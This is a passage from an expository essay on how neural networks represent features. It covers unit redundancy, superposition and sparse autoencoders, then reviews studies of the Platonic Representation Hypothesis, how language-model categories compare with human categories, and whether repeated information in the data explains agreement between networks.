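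The two results are compatible because the second test is much easier to pass. Doimo and colleagues didn't retrain anything, and their network had to distinguish a thousand categories, whereas Nanda and colleagues fitted a new probe to each group of units and tested it on simpler tasks. The redundancy they found also depended heavily on the task, so no single figure describes the layer, as with population redundancy in the brain. To keep 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy, a probe needed only a tenth of the units for the ten categories or for 37 breeds of pet, but half for a hundred categories and four fifths for 102 kinds of flower.

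Average accuracy can also hide a loss of information. When Nanda and colleagues dropped units, accuracy fell mainly in a few categories.

A random group of units can do well even if no two units are copies. Suppose each of a hundred units carries a different random mixture of the same ten features. Any ten units are then generally enough to work out all ten features. Nanda and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation. Random groups containing more than about 20 per cent of a layer's units did nearly as well as the same number of principal components, the directions in which the layer's activity varies most.

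The redundancy faded as the last layer narrowed. A network with only eight units in that layer needed almost all of them, as efficient coding would predict. But neither penalizing correlations between units nor randomly switching units off during training made much difference. The penalty result is weak evidence about decorrelation because it comes from only one strength of the penalty.

Redundancy was higher in networks trained on images with small changes designed to mislead them. This loosely fits the prediction that unreliable signals favour redundancy, but the result would also follow if such training left the network with fewer features to represent.

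### More features than units

*Superposition* is the opposite case, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Each feature has a direction in the space of the units' activity, and the directions are not all at right angles. If feature i has strength a_i and direction w_i (of length 1), the layer's activity is h = Σ a_i w_i. Somebody who reads feature i by projecting the activity onto its direction gets

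w_i · h = a_i + Σ_{j≠i} a_j (w_i · w_j).

The last term is interference from the other features. Suppose that two units represent three features, each either absent (0) or present (1), along directions 120 degrees apart. The product of any two directions is then −1/2. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. If the first two are present, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. Counting a feature as present when its reading is positive gives the right answer in both cases. The code fails only when all three are present, because every reading is then zero. That happens one time in eight if each feature is independently present half the time, but only one time in 8,000 if each is present 5 per cent of the time.

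Superposition therefore works best for sparse features. Its interference is the same problem that Gardner-Medwin and Barlow studied in animals that count events represented by overlapping patterns of activity. The example also shows that uncorrelated units need not correspond to separate concepts. If the three features are independent and equally common, the two units are uncorrelated and have equal variances, so the code is already whitened. Yet neither unit represents one feature separately from the others.

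Nanda and colleagues cite earlier work that found that many units in real networks respond to several unrelated concepts. Superposition would produce such units, but so would rotating a code that has enough units to give each feature its own. Mixed responses alone therefore don't show that capacity is scarce.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to separate the features again. It describes each pattern of activity in the first network as a weighted sum of a few directions, chosen from a list that usually has more directions than there are units. In its basic form, it minimises Olshausen and Field's sparse-coding objective, with a layer's activity in place of an image patch. The main difference is that a trained encoder computes the coefficients in one step instead of searching for the best ones each time.

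The method also shares the limits of sparse coding, because its penalty favours features that are rarely active. As the examples of the crack and the sun on the wall showed, rarity doesn't indicate how widely something is repeated in the world. A feature from one network may reflect structure in the data or just a convenient way of describing that network. To tell these apart, one can give several networks the same inputs and look for features whose activity rises and falls together across them. One also needs to compare two autoencoders trained on the same network as a baseline, since they may divide up the same activity differently.

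Dravid and colleagues (2023) found individual units that respond to the same patterns in a range of vision networks, and called them "Rosetta neurons". *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work. A search for the best matches shows that some features recur, but it is a poor guide to how many do.

### Do pictures and captions have the same neighbours?

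Huh and colleagues hypothesize that networks converge on the same statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn only from pictures and others only from text. Their claim is stronger than the natural abstraction hypothesis because it isn't restricted to repeated information.

They compared networks by their nearest neighbours, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision network represents most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language network represents most similarly. The score is the average proportion of the ten pictures whose captions are among the ten captions. With about a thousand pairs, the score would be 0.01 by chance and 1 if the lists always matched.

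Language networks that predicted text better scored higher, but the scores only reached 0.16, so on average fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement. They also compared 78 vision networks with one another and found that those able to do more tasks had more similar representations.

Their mathematical argument concerns networks that learn which observations tend to occur close together. In the ideal case, the similarity between a network's representations of two observations equals, up to a constant, the log ratio that Tosh and colleagues used to analyze contrastive learning. If each event produced exactly one picture and one caption, that ratio would be the same for captions as for pictures, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on captions would have the same pattern of similarities.

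Real captions leave out details. In the four-patch example, "a sunny wall" fits 4,096 equally likely photographs, and nobody could learn about a particular crack from it. Huh and colleagues accept that the information two sources share limits how far their representations can agree. With that qualification, their hypothesis is much closer to natural abstraction.

### What survived re-testing

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity give larger networks higher scores even when their representations are unrelated. Wider networks have more dimensions, which allow more chance resemblances. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs, a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

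To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures and repeated the whole comparison many times. Let τ be the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed. A raw score s then becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.30 with τ at 0.20, for instance, becomes 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Centred kernel alignment compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items, and its correlation with the language network's ability dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on how far apart the items are.

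*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also describes performance as linked to similarity only in the overlap between nearest neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures Gröger and colleagues contrasted differ in what they compare as well as in scale.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a given one may not be very near. When the researchers searched 15 million items instead, the agreement score between a vision network and a language network fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of networks that both used pictures, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

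Suppose, for example, that two networks agree perfectly about which of a hundred equally common categories an item belongs to, but arrange the items within each category independently. In a collection of 1,000 items, each category has ten members, so both networks list nearly the same ten neighbours and score close to 1. In a collection of a million, each category has 10,000 members. The networks then pick their ten neighbours independently from the same 10,000, and the score drops to about 0.001. The score would stay high if the list of neighbours grew with the collection, always covering one item in a hundred. Koepke and colleagues found that the score did stay stable when they lengthened the lists this way.

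So the original scores mainly reflect agreement about broad categories. Koepke and colleagues give an example in which a vision network matches a picture of a car with a picture of another car in the same pose, while a language network matches the first picture's caption with a caption about the same model of car. Natural abstraction can easily accommodate this difference if the captions don't mention the pose, because the pose is then information found only in the pictures.

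But omissions from captions don't fully explain the disagreement between vision and language networks. Koepke and colleagues obtained captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. Longer captions improved agreement at first, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision networks. They conclude that vision and language networks share coarse structure but organise the finer detail differently. One of their comparisons supports this less well than the others. Agreement about the arrangement of items within a category was 77 to 85 per cent as high as it was between vision networks, and the figure for the average positions of whole categories works out at nearly the same, 84 per cent.

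They also checked whether agreement with vision networks has kept rising as language networks have improved. It partly has, if ability is measured by text prediction and everyday inference. If ability is measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge instead, recent networks don't follow the earlier trend, and their agreement seems to have levelled off.

All these measures test for a closer match than natural-abstraction theory guarantees. Two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, but they may encode their content differently. Suppose two networks both represent exactly how bright and how damp a wall is, but one stretches the brightness scale tenfold and the other stretches the dampness scale. Each representation would determine the other, but many walls would have different nearest neighbours in the two.

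Huh and colleagues cite Merullo and colleagues (2022), who joined a vision network to a language network with a single linear map. The combined system captioned pictures and answered questions about them well. A linear map can evidently carry a lot of useful information between the two networks, although good captions don't require all the information in the vision network's representations.

### Categories in people and language models

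Networks could agree with one another and still categorize things differently from people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with data from psychological experiments of the 1970s, including Rosch's. The data cover 1,049 items, such as "robin" and "chair", in 34 categories, and include people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. The comparison required access to the models' internal representations, so it excluded closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

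Shani and colleagues sorted each model's representations of the items into as many clusters as there were human categories, using *k-means*, a method that forms clusters whose members lie close to their average. At their best layers, the models scored about 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match with the human categories. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million adjustable weights, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times its size.

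Agreement within categories was much weaker. For most models, the closeness of a word to its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", had a correlation below 0.2 with how typical people consider that item. However, the distance between two words is a crude measure, and a model might represent typicality in some other way.

Shani and colleagues then asked how efficient the categories are. For items X sorted into categories C, they calculated

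L = I(X;C) + βD,

where D is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the average for its category. The first term is the information that a category gives about which item it is. Eight items in two groups of four score 1 bit, and in four pairs they score 2. Lower values of L are better. With β set to 1, clusters from every model scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that language models compress aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories that preserve more meaning.

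The comparison favours the models, because k-means searches for clusters with a small D and D uses the models' own distances. Suppose a model places four items at 0, 1, 3 and 4 on a line. K-means pairs 0 with 1 and 3 with 4, so D is 0.25 and L is 1.25. If people pair 0 with 3 and 1 with 4, D is 2.25 and L is 3.25. Any human pairing that differs from the model's will score worse, however useful it is to people. (When groups differ in size, the first term also varies, so the model's clusters needn't always win.)

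The result therefore shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in the models' representations, but it doesn't show that people compress less. A fairer test would also score both sets of categories with distances based on people's judgements of similarity. Efficiency by this measure doesn't seem to make a model more capable, since Shani and colleagues found no correlation between L and performance on a test of general knowledge. And because L doesn't measure how widely a piece of information is repeated in the data, it can't show whether repetition explains the categories that models and people share.

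### Does repetition cause the agreement?

Networks may agree because people train them on similar data in similar ways. Gröger and colleagues cite work that attributes convergence to the networks' training data, size and objectives. Huh and colleagues add that researchers often want systems that resemble people, and that they all tend to choose designs that suit the available hardware. Even a varied collection of photographs and texts records the world at human scales, through instruments that people designed and pointed at things that interested them. Similar representations of dogs and chairs may reflect the structure of that record, and other records could have a different structure.

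This is a serious objection to the claim that networks converge on reality itself. It is weaker against the theory of natural latents, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes that two minds assign the same probabilities to the same observable parts. The theory needs evidence that repetition within shared data determines what networks agree about.

Most of the results don't test whether agreement depends on how much the data repeat. The comparisons among 78 vision networks, Gröger and colleagues' 204 pairs, and the match between language models and human categories all show agreement, but none of these studies varied the amount of repetition.

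Huh and colleagues' experiment with captions comes closer. They used a language model to shorten detailed descriptions of pictures, and found that representations of the more detailed versions agreed better with those of vision networks. The theory predicts this effect, because a detailed caption repeats more of what the picture shows. But longer captions are also easier to tell apart, which could raise the agreement score by itself. The levelling-off that Koepke and colleagues found suggests that shared information is only one of the limits on agreement.

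Koepke and colleagues also cite Tjandrasuwita and colleagues (2025), who found that agreement between networks depends on the balance between information that two kinds of data share and information unique to one of them. Of all these results, this one bears most directly on whether shared information causes agreement. But it only concerns information shared between two kinds of data, while a natural latent may also be repeated across many parts of a single picture.

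Patterns of co-occurrence can be enough to make representations of colour agree. Huh and colleagues built a representation using only how often colours occur near one another in small photographs. Both this representation and those from language models trained on text roughly matched the layout of colours in human perception. This is good evidence that photographs and text can yield the same structure, but the study didn't compare colours that recur widely in the data with colours that don't.

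*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations can't determine what a representation is about. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, an element that two networks share might represent cows, grass or either one. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*. To solve it, the paper proposes examining how a network uses its representations in tasks. The problem matters less for natural latents, since two things that always occur together in the data carry the same information, but it matters a great deal for determining whether a network has the concept of a cow.

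Artificial images would allow a direct test of whether repetition makes networks agree. An experimenter could create two features that are equally common, equally useful for the training task and equal in total area, but spread one across every patch of the image and confine the other to a single patch. Natural abstraction predicts that separately trained networks would agree better about the feature that appears in every patch. If they agreed equally well about both, usefulness or frequency would explain the agreement better than repetition.
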